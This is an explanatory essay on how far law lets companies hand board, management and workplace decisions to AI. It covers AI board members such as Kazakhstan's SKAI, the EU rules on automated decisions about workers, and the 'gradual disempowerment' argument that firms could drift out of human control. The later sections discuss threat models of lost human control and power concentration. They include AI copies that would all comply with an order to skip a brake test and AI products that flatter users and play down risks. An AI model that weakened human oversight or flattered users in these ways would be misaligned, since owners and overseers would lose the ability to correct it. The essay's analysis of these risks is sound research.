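German and Delaware law allow only people to sit on a company's board, and European law limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect individual workers. Companies may leave most other decisions to software, including what to order and which job a press does first. Even where the law requires a person, that person may have little to do. A director can lawfully approve a plan that somebody else worked out, and a manager who signs a dismissal may have spent only a minute considering it.

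### What directors have to do themselves

The German Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to run the company "on its own responsibility". Every member of the management and supervisory boards must be a natural person, meaning a human being, so the AI agents that BMW plans for board level can't join either board.

Many of the largest American companies are registered in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a board in charge of each company's business and requires every director to be a natural person. A company's founding document can give the board's powers to another person, but software is not legally a person.

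The law lets directors delegate. When Möslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, examined whether they could delegate to AI, neither statutes nor courts had dealt with the question, so he reasoned from the rules on human delegates. He argues that a board can leave many decisions to software, but not those at what an American court called the "heart of the management". Most countries don't define this core, but documents from the drafting of Swiss law define it as setting the company's strategic goals, choosing the means to reach them and checking progress. Under that definition, a board could let software order parts within limits, but not choose the company's aims. Möslein concludes that directors must select an AI system carefully, supervise it and broadly understand how it works, though not every line of its code.

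Directors also owe the company a duty of care. In Germany, they aren't liable for a business decision that goes wrong if they could reasonably believe they were acting on adequate information and in the company's interest. If the company sues them, they have to prove that they took enough care. Delaware law is more lenient. Courts there presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith, and anyone who challenges it for carelessness has to show gross negligence. *The Delaware Way*, published by the State of Delaware, describes this as deference to directors who act "loyally and carefully". Many Delaware companies also exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though they can't legally do so for bad faith.

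Both legal systems let directors rely on advice. For more than six decades, Delaware has protected directors who do so, according to Uebler (2020). They are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI agent is not an officer, an employee or any other kind of person. If it sends a report straight to the board, the directors may therefore lack this protection, unless a court treats the report as one of the company's records. They are probably safer if the chief financial officer checks and presents the report.

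In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that board members who rely on legal advice must choose an independent and qualified adviser, give that adviser all the facts, and check whether the answer is plausible. German lawyers now discuss applying similar tests to AI. The independence requirement could be hard to meet if the company that sells the software also stands to gain from the software's recommendations.

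### A plant closure nobody can explain

Suppose an AI agent recommends that a carmaker close a plant with 3,000 workers. Closing it would cost €400 million and save €100 million a year, paying for itself in four years. The savings estimate depends on a forecast that the plant would otherwise run at 55% of capacity. At 75%, closing it would save only €20 million a year and take 20 years to pay for itself. The board approves the plan after a short discussion, and none of the directors can say where the 55% forecast came from.

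The directors should know the main assumptions, the alternatives and what would change the recommendation. They don't have to understand the agent's neural network, just as they don't have to understand metallurgy to approve a new press. Here they could ask the head of production to compare the 55% forecast with the order book, and have someone calculate the savings under a range of other forecasts. These checks could settle in a few days whether the closure makes sense.

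In Germany the directors would have trouble defending themselves if the closure turned out badly. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that managers must exhaust the available sources of information, as KPMG Law's *Business judgement rule in the use of AI* points out. The law firm recommends keeping the prompts, the documents managers gave the AI system and the results, because managers who can't show the basis for a decision can't claim the law's protection. Such records help to show what the board asked, but not whether anybody understood the answer.

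Shareholders in a Delaware company would have a harder case, but they could still win. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company, Trans Union, in a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute oral presentation. In 2003, in an opinion published by Delaware Courts, a judge let shareholders sue Disney's directors over the hiring and dismissal of its president, Michael Ovitz. The judge called liability for lack of care rare, but the complaint suggested that the directors "failed to exercise any business judgment". The directors won at trial. A Delaware board that questions an AI agent's forecast and still makes a bad decision is probably safe, but one that asks nothing looks more like the board described in the Disney complaint.

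The workers at the plant usually can't sue over any of this, since the directors owe their duty of care to the company. But in Germany, the employer must inform the works council of a planned closure and discuss it with them. The works council can ask what the 55% is based on. If the two sides don't agree on compensation for the workers, a conciliation committee can impose a compensation plan, but it can't forbid the closure.

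Directors may one day face claims for ignoring AI as well. In *When Machines Call the Shots* (Duke University, 2023), the legal researcher Floris Mertens wrote that the duty to be well informed could become a duty to use AI, but that AI was still too expensive to justify this. That objection is weaker now that AI is much cheaper. A sensible rule would make directors consider the agent's advice without making it risky to reject. If they had to justify every rejection in court but never an approval, they would soon learn to approve, and the agent would gain real authority without any change in the law.

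### AI systems with a seat on the board

Three companies have announced AI systems as members or observers of their boards. The first was Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong. In 2014 the media reported that it had given an algorithm called VITAL a vote on its investments. VITAL helped the firm approve funding for two companies, Insilico Medicine and Pathway Pharmaceuticals, though someone at the firm admitted that VITAL wasn't really AI yet. Hong Kong law did not recognise VITAL as a director, and according to Möslein the human directors treated it as an observer.

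International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group, called its AI system an observer from the start. IHC (2024) announced that Aiden Insight, developed by the technology company G42 with Microsoft, would give the board analysis and risk assessments. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence board observer appointed by International Holding board of directors* confirms that the system has no vote. At its first board meeting, on 6 May 2024, it analysed decades of business data and market trends. IHC credits it with helping the board make well-informed decisions but doesn't name any of them. Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025) reports that IHC introduced a second version a year later, which runs on the company's own premises.

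Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone furthest by presenting SKAI, a neural network that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, as an independent board member with voting rights (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). At its first meeting with SKAI, the board, which the prime minister chairs, discussed the fund's nine-month results and large infrastructure projects (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*). The fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items", but Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment illegal (Birchall, *Bots in the boardroom*, 2026).

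Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural persons as directors, which calls into question the seat that SKAI, an AI system, holds on the board of the fund Samruk-Kazyna. According to Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the fund's defence is that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov, a lawyer, replies that this law settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. Directors also may not delegate their work, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents and would have to sign its ballot when the board votes in writing. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case somebody has a decision annulled because SKAI took part.

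Official descriptions of SKAI have become more modest. The Samruk-Kazyna fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but the fund's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members and not as one of the four independent ones. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for a railway company the fund owns, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

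SKAI's vote also has limited effect. If all seven human members vote, SKAI can at most turn a 4–3 result into a 4–4 tie. It could decide a matter if one of them were absent and the rest split evenly. The government can dismiss any member early, and it could also end the pilot. On 1 December, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reported that the fund has a new head.

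| System | Company | Legal status | Vote | Actual role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, 2014 | Deep Knowledge Ventures | Observer, not a director | None recognised in law | Analysed possible investments |
| Aiden Insight, 2024 | IHC | Observer | None | Analyses data and risks for the board |
| SKAI, 2025 | Samruk-Kazyna | Pilot member; the regulator disputes the appointment | Yes, but possibly invalid | Analyses documents and votes on agenda items |

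According to a World Economic Forum report mentioned in Duke University's article, human directors would routinely share their powers with artificial ones by 2026. That hasn't happened. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, told Birchall he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but said this was "very uncommon".

### How directors use AI themselves

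Directors much more often use AI to prepare for meetings. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge that it uses an AI agent to support its board. Its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyse material. Birchall reports that directors elsewhere have AI summarise long papers and tidy up minutes. A director at one company asks it to argue against every proposed acquisition, which spares colleagues an awkward task. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job.

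Nobody has good figures on how common this is. Duke University's article cites a study for the European Commission in which 13% of responding EU companies used AI in the boardroom and another 26% planned to, but the study predates most of today's tools. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, recently surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Of the directors, 49% said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make.

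Birchall also reports that boards often use AI without a formal policy, but gives no figure. This can cause trouble even if every answer is correct. Suppose two directors have different chatbots summarise 300 pages of board papers, and one summary leaves out a warning about the pension fund. Without a policy, the chair may not know that anyone relied on a summary, and nobody may have kept a copy. The directors may also have sent confidential figures to an outside company. A practice note on the website of the German Corporate Governance Code (DCGK) treats AI as part of the core work of supervisory boards, so members can't simply leave such questions to the IT department.

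Boards oversee executives, but if the executives choose the directors' AI system and what it can read, they also influence what the directors notice. One chief executive told the head of Diligent, which makes software for boards, that he would immediately replace a couple of his board members with AI. He asked about paying half what the directors cost and said, "I want to make them nervous." He was half joking, but a director who fears being replaced by a program is less likely to challenge the executive who buys it.

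### Automated decisions about workers in Europe

Company law deals with who runs the firm, but workers in the European Union get most of their protection against automated decisions from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Dismissing a worker or rejecting a job application would normally qualify, but delaying a lunch break by ten minutes would not.

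A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that someone who fears for their job can refuse freely.

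Whether the rule applies then depends on the meaning of "solely". The EU's Court of Justice considered this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been fully answerable, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

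The same reasoning could apply to much of hiring. When software draws up a manager's shortlist, its ranking is the decision for every applicant left off. If a supplier provides the ranking and the employer nearly always follows it, the supplier may also be responsible under Article 22.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's removal of several drivers from its platform over suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge.

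But Article 22 does not apply when a person really makes the decision. In the Amazon case, software set the standard and picked out the worker, but a manager chose to excuse some of the idle minutes and issue a warning for the rest. Had this happened in the EU, Article 22 probably would not have covered the warning, because a person decided on it. The worker could still have relied on other data-protection rules, including the right to see the data.

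The EU's AI Act covers such cases better. It classes software as high-risk if companies use it to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. An employer that uses such a system will have to tell workers and their representatives beforehand, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign someone with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The supplier has to build the system so that this person can understand its limits, ignore its output and stop it. These duties don't require a person to approve each decision, so an employer could meet them with a supervisor who watches a system that assigns thousands of tasks a day.

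These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Since February 2025, however, employers have been barred from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The clearest requirement for a human decision is in the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through a platform, such as a ride-hailing driver or food courier. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations.

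Under EU law, a courier therefore has stronger protection against dismissal by software than most factory workers do. The directive covers companies that organise work for customers through an app or website and use automated systems to do it. It doesn't cover a carmaker that uses the same software to give its own employees tasks and warnings. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workplaces, but Parliament can't propose such a law itself.

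### What German works councils can block

Under German law, an employer must consult the works council before every dismissal and sign the dismissal by hand on paper. A dismissal that lacks either step is void, so an AI agent can't lawfully dismiss anyone by email. The signature shows who is responsible, but a manager can sign dismissal letters without reading the files.

Works councils have their strongest rights over technology that monitors employees. The employer needs their agreement to introduce it, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The statute covers devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance, which the Federal Labour Court interprets as any device that can do so, whatever the employer intends. An agent that orders door seals would usually be covered if it records which planner overrode it and when. The works council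 could then insist that managers never use these records to judge planners, which would protect the planners' freedom to disagree with the software.

A 2021 reform gave works councils new rights that explicitly cover AI. A council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert at the employer's expense, once the two sides agree on the terms. The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. If AI helps draw up guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, the council can withhold consent, just as it can when people write them.

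The works council's rights depend on whether the software monitors employees or affects personnel decisions, not on how much it decides. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. An agent that chose suppliers and recorded nothing about employees could likewise leave the works council with little more than a right to information.

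An agreement with the works council can require human decisions where the law does not. Volkswagen promises human decisions in "sensitive HR matters", but this is company policy, which the company could change. A works agreement that contained the same promise and defined "sensitive" would bind the employer, and the works council could go to court over a breach.

### Fewer limits in the United States

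No general US federal law requires private companies to have a person make decisions about their workers. In nearly every state, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason that isn't specifically illegal, so it can also let software choose. The main federal limit is discrimination law, which covers decisions made by software as well as by managers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man over 40 who said he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs sued Workday, whose software many of the employers used. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. The case is about whether the software's results were fair, not whether a human should have made the decisions.

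Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits at only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the city's law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and employers can decide for themselves that theirs do not.

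California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that fully or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as hiring and dismissal. From January 2027 companies will have to give people notice and information about it and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Two months later President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies can't be sure how long the existing laws will last.

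### When human sign-off is a real check

In New York, California and the EU, a company can avoid some legal duties by having a person review the software's output before a decision is made. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, but no reason to make the review thorough. Regulators have tried to prevent token reviews. European data-protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. California's rules similarly require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

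A company can fairly easily work out whether a reviewer has enough time. Suppose software proposes 60 written warnings a day, and one personnel officer reviews them in an eight-hour shift. That leaves eight minutes for each. If reading the records takes five minutes and hearing the worker's side takes 20, the officer can properly review only 19 a day. The company then needs at least three more officers, or software that proposes fewer warnings.

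The reviewing officer also needs information that doesn't come from the software. A summary that reads "48 minutes idle, no valid reason" leaves little to decide. The officer has to see the scans, know whether a machine was down, and ask the worker what happened. It also helps to know how often the software has been wrong in similar cases. Without that, an officer who doubts a proposal can't tell whether to trust the software or their own judgment.

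An officer's power to refuse is harder to judge from outside. A company may formally allow refusals but make them take much more work than approvals. If approving a warning takes ten seconds and refusing it takes a 15-minute form, an officer with two hours for 40 warnings can refuse no more than seven, even if 20 are wrong. The officer's bosses may also treat refusals as a sign of poor performance. A court could ask how often officers refuse, how much time each case gets and what happened to officers who refused often.

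Even reviewers with all of this may not be good at the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Having a reviewer can also make a bad system look acceptable and shift the blame to the person who signs off. Green proposes requiring public agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Employers could do the same by testing their reviewers on old cases with known answers.

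### Would stricter rules slow useful systems?

Businesses have good reasons to object to mandatory review. It takes time and money, and workers may also want a quick answer. If someone asks to swap a shift tonight, a review days later is too late to help. People can also make decisions worse, as Hoffman and colleagues found with hiring, so a law that encouraged managers to overrule job tests could harm both employers and good applicants.

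Lawmakers have responded to the burden these rules place on companies by delaying some and proposing to loosen others. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in hiring and other important decisions in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 after companies complained. The European Commission argued for delaying the AI Act's duties because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. In November 2025 it also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

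The cost of requiring people to make decisions depends heavily on which decisions the rules cover. A company with 10,000 workers might dismiss 200 a year. Carefully reviewing each dismissal for an hour would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time, and cost €12,000 at €60 an hour. The same company might assign 2.2 million shifts a year, and even one minute for each would take more than 36,000 hours, enough to keep over 20 people busy all year. Requiring a person to decide every dismissal would hardly slow the company down, but extending the rule to shifts would make scheduling software nearly useless.

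The company could let the software assign shifts and give workers a quick way to complain to someone who can change the rota. That person would also need to see whether the same workers keep getting the worst hours, which nobody would notice by checking one shift at a time. The evidence from hiring doesn't count against careful review of dismissals, because the hiring managers could follow their own preferences and didn't have to examine evidence or hear the other side. A dismissed worker needs someone who can explain the decision and reverse it, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the average manager.

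## Could companies slip out of human control altogether?

The law requires people on a company's board, but it can't ensure that they control the company. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of most companies, and of governments and culture, while directors and shareholders stay in place. On this hypothesis, people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces them in running those institutions. It concerns AI that can do nearly all the work people do, far more than carmakers have handed over so far. Critics mostly accept that competition will push companies to delegate more to AI, but many doubt that everybody would lose control as a result.

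### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that economies serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. Markets supply whatever somebody will pay for, which has included human trafficking.

According to the second premise, people keep companies useful to them in two ways. They do it deliberately when they strike, boycott a brand or vote for a safety law. They also do it without trying, because companies need their labour and spending. A carmaker has to offer engineers wages they will accept and build cars that people with wages want to buy. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than strikes or boycotts, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it.

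A company's need for staff also limits what its leaders can do. A chief executive who wants to hide a brake fault needs engineers and lawyers to help, and any of them can refuse or call a regulator. Staff don't always refuse. Engineers at Volkswagen helped build the software used to cheat on diesel emissions tests. But an executive who needs nobody's help doesn't face the risk that someone will refuse or report the fault.

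The third premise is that replacing people weakens both kinds of influence. A strike by planners achieves little if agents order the parts. Companies have reasons to replace people, since they can copy software cheaply and pay no social security contributions for it. They may also stop investing in people before agents can do the work. If a carmaker stops training planners in 2027 because it expects agents to order everything by 2030, it will by then have too few planners to order the parts without agents.

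Fourth, AI may be better than people at pursuing profits that harm customers. A carmaker's finance arm can already earn money by lending buyers more than they can afford, and it could do this much more with AI that predicts who will sign. Fifth, people's loss of influence in one area spreads to others. The tobacco industry used its profits to shape laws and public attitudes for decades, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

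The last premise is that these changes add up until people can no longer direct resources or influence events. In a milder version, people remain prosperous through shares or state payments but make fewer and fewer economic decisions. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

The first two premises describe today's economy reasonably well. The third depends on AI becoming a better substitute for nearly everyone, since people who lost jobs to machines in the past could usually move to other work. The last is the most speculative, because it requires every remaining source of human influence to fail at about the same time.

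### How this could happen without AI seeking power

A company could slip out of human control without any AI system wanting power or disobeying an instruction. Suppose a carmaker lets an agent order screws, then door seals, then engines, because each time it makes fewer mistakes than the planners. The company doesn't replace planners who retire. Department heads who used to ask the planners why inventory was rising now ask the agent, and the board reads summaries that a second agent writes from the first one's reports. Ten years later, nobody on the board can say why the company buys from the suppliers it does, even though every step saved money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same general point, that reasonable individual decisions can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and revise aims.

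A board that notices the problem could keep its planners, but it would have to pay for them while its rivals did not. How much this matters depends on the size of the saving. Suppose two carmakers start at the same size and grow by reinvesting their profits. One grows by 5% a year, and the other, which has dropped its human checks, grows by 6%. After 20 years the second is only about 21% larger than the first. If it grew by 10% a year instead, it would be about two and a half times as large. Competition alone would therefore take decades to drive out a careful company with a small disadvantage, though its executives might copy the rival long before that.

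Low profits leave companies less money to spend on caution. Checks that cost 1% of revenue would have taken more than two fifths of the operating profit that BMW's car business made in the second quarter of 2026. If BMW reached its target margin of 8–10%, the same checks would take about a tenth of the profit.

Customers could also lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Critch and Russell in which automated companies come to trade mainly with each other because they can close deals faster that way. Such companies would no longer depend on people as workers or buyers. For now, carmakers still have to please people who drive, but a carmaker might one day sell most of its vans to delivery companies whose software chooses them by cost per parcel rather than comfort.

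### Companies run entirely by AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagining companies in which AI does every job, including the chief executive's. Patel thinks people pay too much attention to how clever a single AI will be and too little to a company's ability to copy it. In the essay's main example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive. The copies set product strategy, review code and negotiate, and a central AI absorbs what they all learn.

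At a carmaker with 30 plants, one manager might discover that a supplier's door seals leak in severe cold. Today the other 29 may hear about it at a meeting months later, or when their own customers complain. Copies of an AI manager could all receive the information within minutes. The carmaker could also copy all the AI managers at its best plant to a new one, which it can't do with people.

Copying would also remove some protection against bad decisions. If headquarters tells 30 human managers to skip a brake test, one of them may refuse. Thirty copies of the same AI will probably all comply or all refuse. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each inspector has a 5% chance of missing a fault in a part. It is practically impossible for 30 people checking independently to all miss it, but if 30 copies examine the same data in the same way, the chance that they all miss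 it stays close to 5%.

Patel expects automated companies to have almost no miscommunication and no employees who put their own interests first. The sepsis test by Srinivasan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since agents running on the same model still left problems for each other to solve. Patel also expects a worse conflict between AI managers, who know everything about the business, and shareholders, who know "roughly nothing". He suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive. A dozen directors who meet a few times a year would then have to judge the results.

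Such a company would still learn from its losses that it had misjudged its customers, but a profitable company can do things its owners would object to if they knew. Patel gave the whole picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

Companies might replace their human managers before their board members or manual workers. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Later companies keep a human board and employ people for physical tasks, but have practically no humans in management. The same could happen at a car plant, since robots may take longer to learn to fit a wiring harness than software takes to learn to write a production plan.

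### Owners keep their rights

If AI ran a carmaker, somebody would still own the shares. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if people no longer earn wages, the income will go to the owners of capital, who will be human unless someone changes the law. Competition gives a carmaker's owners no reason to hand shares to its AI, because they can compete just as well by letting the AI earn as much as possible and keeping the money. If the owners dislike the results, they can elect a board that replaces the AI.

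But owners can collect dividends without controlling how a company is run. Suppose a pension fund holds shares in 2,000 companies and each holds 15 votes a year. At ten minutes a vote, the fund would need 5,000 hours a year, which is nearly three people working full time. Many funds buy advice on how to vote from specialised firms. Some asset managers have begun to replace these advisers with their own AI tools, according to *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a company's AI writes a proposal and a fund's AI decides how to vote on it, shareholders may approve a policy that nobody has read.

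Automation could also strengthen owners. They hire managers because nobody can foresee every situation. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that where software can compute a decision, owners could put detailed instructions in a company's charter or a contract and do without the manager. They would depend less on a manager's loyalty, but directors' duties of loyalty and care would protect them less, because those duties govern decisions that involve discretion. Fixed instructions could also serve owners badly when something unexpected happens, such as a war that closes a shipping route.

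Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning property doesn't guarantee lasting influence, although in this case the influence passed to other people.

Davidson replies that owners will have AI advisers too, and that truthful ones would warn them in time. Much therefore depends on whether the owners' adviser is independent. If it runs on the same model as the company's AI managers and reads only their reports, it will probably miss what they miss.

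### Mistakes are expensive

Companies also have a selfish reason to keep control, since badly controlled AI costs them money. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They give self-driving cars as one example. Waymo, which they describe as the most careful of four companies, got ahead. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

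Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops, such as a daily spending limit that halts an ordering agent, to having people approve every decision. They expect that such approval would either become a formality or make the company lose to a less careful rival. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

The cost of mistakes restrains a company only if the company bears it. Suppose checks on an AI system that designs brakes cost €50 million a year and prevent one €2 billion disaster every 20 years. Without the checks, disasters would cost an average of €100 million a year, so the checks are worthwhile. But if the carmaker would pay only €800 million per disaster, and injured drivers and others would bear the rest, its own average loss is €40 million a year, and it saves money by dropping the checks. Narayanan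 and Kapoor recognise this problem, and point out that similar races to cut safety in mining, meatpacking and aviation ended once regulation made companies bear the costs.

Liability gives companies less reason to keep human checks as AI improves. If the brake system improves until the checks would prevent only one disaster a century, the average loss without them is €20 million a year. Even a carmaker that pays for all of it would then drop checks that cost €50 million. That wouldn't be reckless, but it would leave fewer people who understand the brakes. So the cost of mistakes is a good reason to expect human control while AI is unreliable, but a much weaker one once AI is reliable.

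Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than people at making judgements. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. Such forecasts matter when a carmaker decides where to build a factory.

If AI does make better forecasts and fewer mistakes, people may be right to let it decide. Davidson argues that refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish or incompetent, and AI that faithfully pursued their aims could give them more control over events. Delegation alone is therefore a poor sign that people have lost power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

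### Power for a few people

Davidson's main objection is that somebody would still be in charge. Davidson thinks everyone could lose power even if AI does what its developers intend, but guesses this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how a tiny number of people, with no effective oversight, could end up controlling millions of AI systems that had displaced most workers.

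For most employees of a carmaker, it would make little difference whether three shareholders or no human at all controlled the company. But it would affect what others could do about it. Courts and tax authorities can deal with three shareholders, but if competition forces the company to act as it does, replacing its owners won't change its behavior.

For the last few people in charge to lose control as well, they would have to keep competing even though their own advisers warned them where it would lead. Davidson finds this hard to believe of a few dozen people who could simply agree to stop. Ordinary companies may find it harder to agree, because there are many more of them and competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Carmakers that all wanted to keep human planners might therefore need a government to require it.

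Davidson also sketches a version in which such warnings fail. Many AI companies compete to sell products that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who insist on truthful AI keep their money, but they start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. This scenario is coherent, but it requires most people to ignore good evidence for years.

### People may resist

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out what people do when they see a change coming. These accounts include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. In reality, people organise, and governments and companies respond. For example, a works council at a German carmaker can already block software that monitors employees.

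The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and laws, and explain why they expect them to weaken. They also propose legal limits on AI's autonomy, but expect companies to look for ways around them if they are costly. They don't estimate how quickly resistance would weaken compared with how quickly AI would spread. Jedlička doesn't either, and does not promise a good outcome. Conflict over AI could reverse the trend or change it abruptly, and might do more damage than the technology.

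Davidson adds that a slow change gives people time to understand the problem and fix it. This is true of some problems, as when a carmaker finds it has too much stock and corrects that within weeks. But a carmaker that has let its last planners go may need years to train new ones.

Few studies from 2026 directly test whether companies could slip out of human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent agents. If such teams win because they are faster, but the people in them produce work that doesn't reflect human values, companies could drift out of human control even though a person still takes part in every task. The study doesn't test this argument in a company.

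### What to look for at a carmaker

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Both figures would be useful, but a carmaker could let AI make 90% of its decisions and remain in control if people could still change what the AI does. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that if companies make AI easier to use without strengthening human authority, machines will start more decisions and people will intervene less. A carmaker could test this prediction and look for some more specific signs.

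One sign that a company is slipping out of human control is that people stop overriding its AI. Suppose planners change 8% of an AI agent's orders in one year and 1% three years later. If independent experts check a random sample and find that the share of bad orders has also fallen from 8% to 1%, the planners have less to correct. If 5% are still bad, at least four out of five bad orders get through. The experts should judge the orders without seeing the agent's reasons. It would also help to ask planners to recalculate some of the orders they approved from the stock figures and the production plan. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* distinguishes approvals that reconstruct a decision from those that only ratify it, and a planner who can't redo the calculation has probably only ratified the order.

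People may also be unable to run the process without the system. To find out, the carmaker would have to run a trial in simulation, then switch off the ordering agent at one plant for a few days and let people take over. If a plant that normally builds 1,000 cars a day still builds 800, its managers can shut the agent down when they need to, but if it builds only 100, they will tolerate serious problems before doing so. The company should repeat the exercise every year with its current staff, since bringing back retired experts would hide the problem. *Unmitigated?* quotes IBM's warning that agents could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently, so the results may get worse even if the number of staff stays the same.

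People can still control a company that can't run without an AI system, just as they can control a car plant that can't run without electricity. But electricity is the same from any supplier, while a new ordering agent may make different choices, and somebody has to be able to tell whether they are worse.

Executives might also believe they set the company's aims when the software does. The carmaker should record who proposed each target and how often the board rejected the software's proposals. A better test is to change an aim and see whether the software's decisions change. If the board doubles the weight on late deliveries, a copy of the system running on last month's data should choose to hold more stock of critical parts or use nearer suppliers. If its decisions barely change, engineers should check whether it had options that would have served the new aim better. If it did, the board's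 instruction doesn't determine the orders.

The most serious sign would be that owners can't reverse a policy. The expense of reversing it proves little by itself. If an AI system closed a carmaker's seat factory and gave the work to a supplier, a new factory would take three years and €600 million, but it would be just as expensive if human executives had closed the old one. Evidence of lost control would have to show that most shareholders wanted the reversal and the board ordered it, but the company didn't carry it out or soon returned to the old policy. Investigators would then need to find out whether a contract prevented the reversal, nobody knew how to do it, or competition made it unaffordable.

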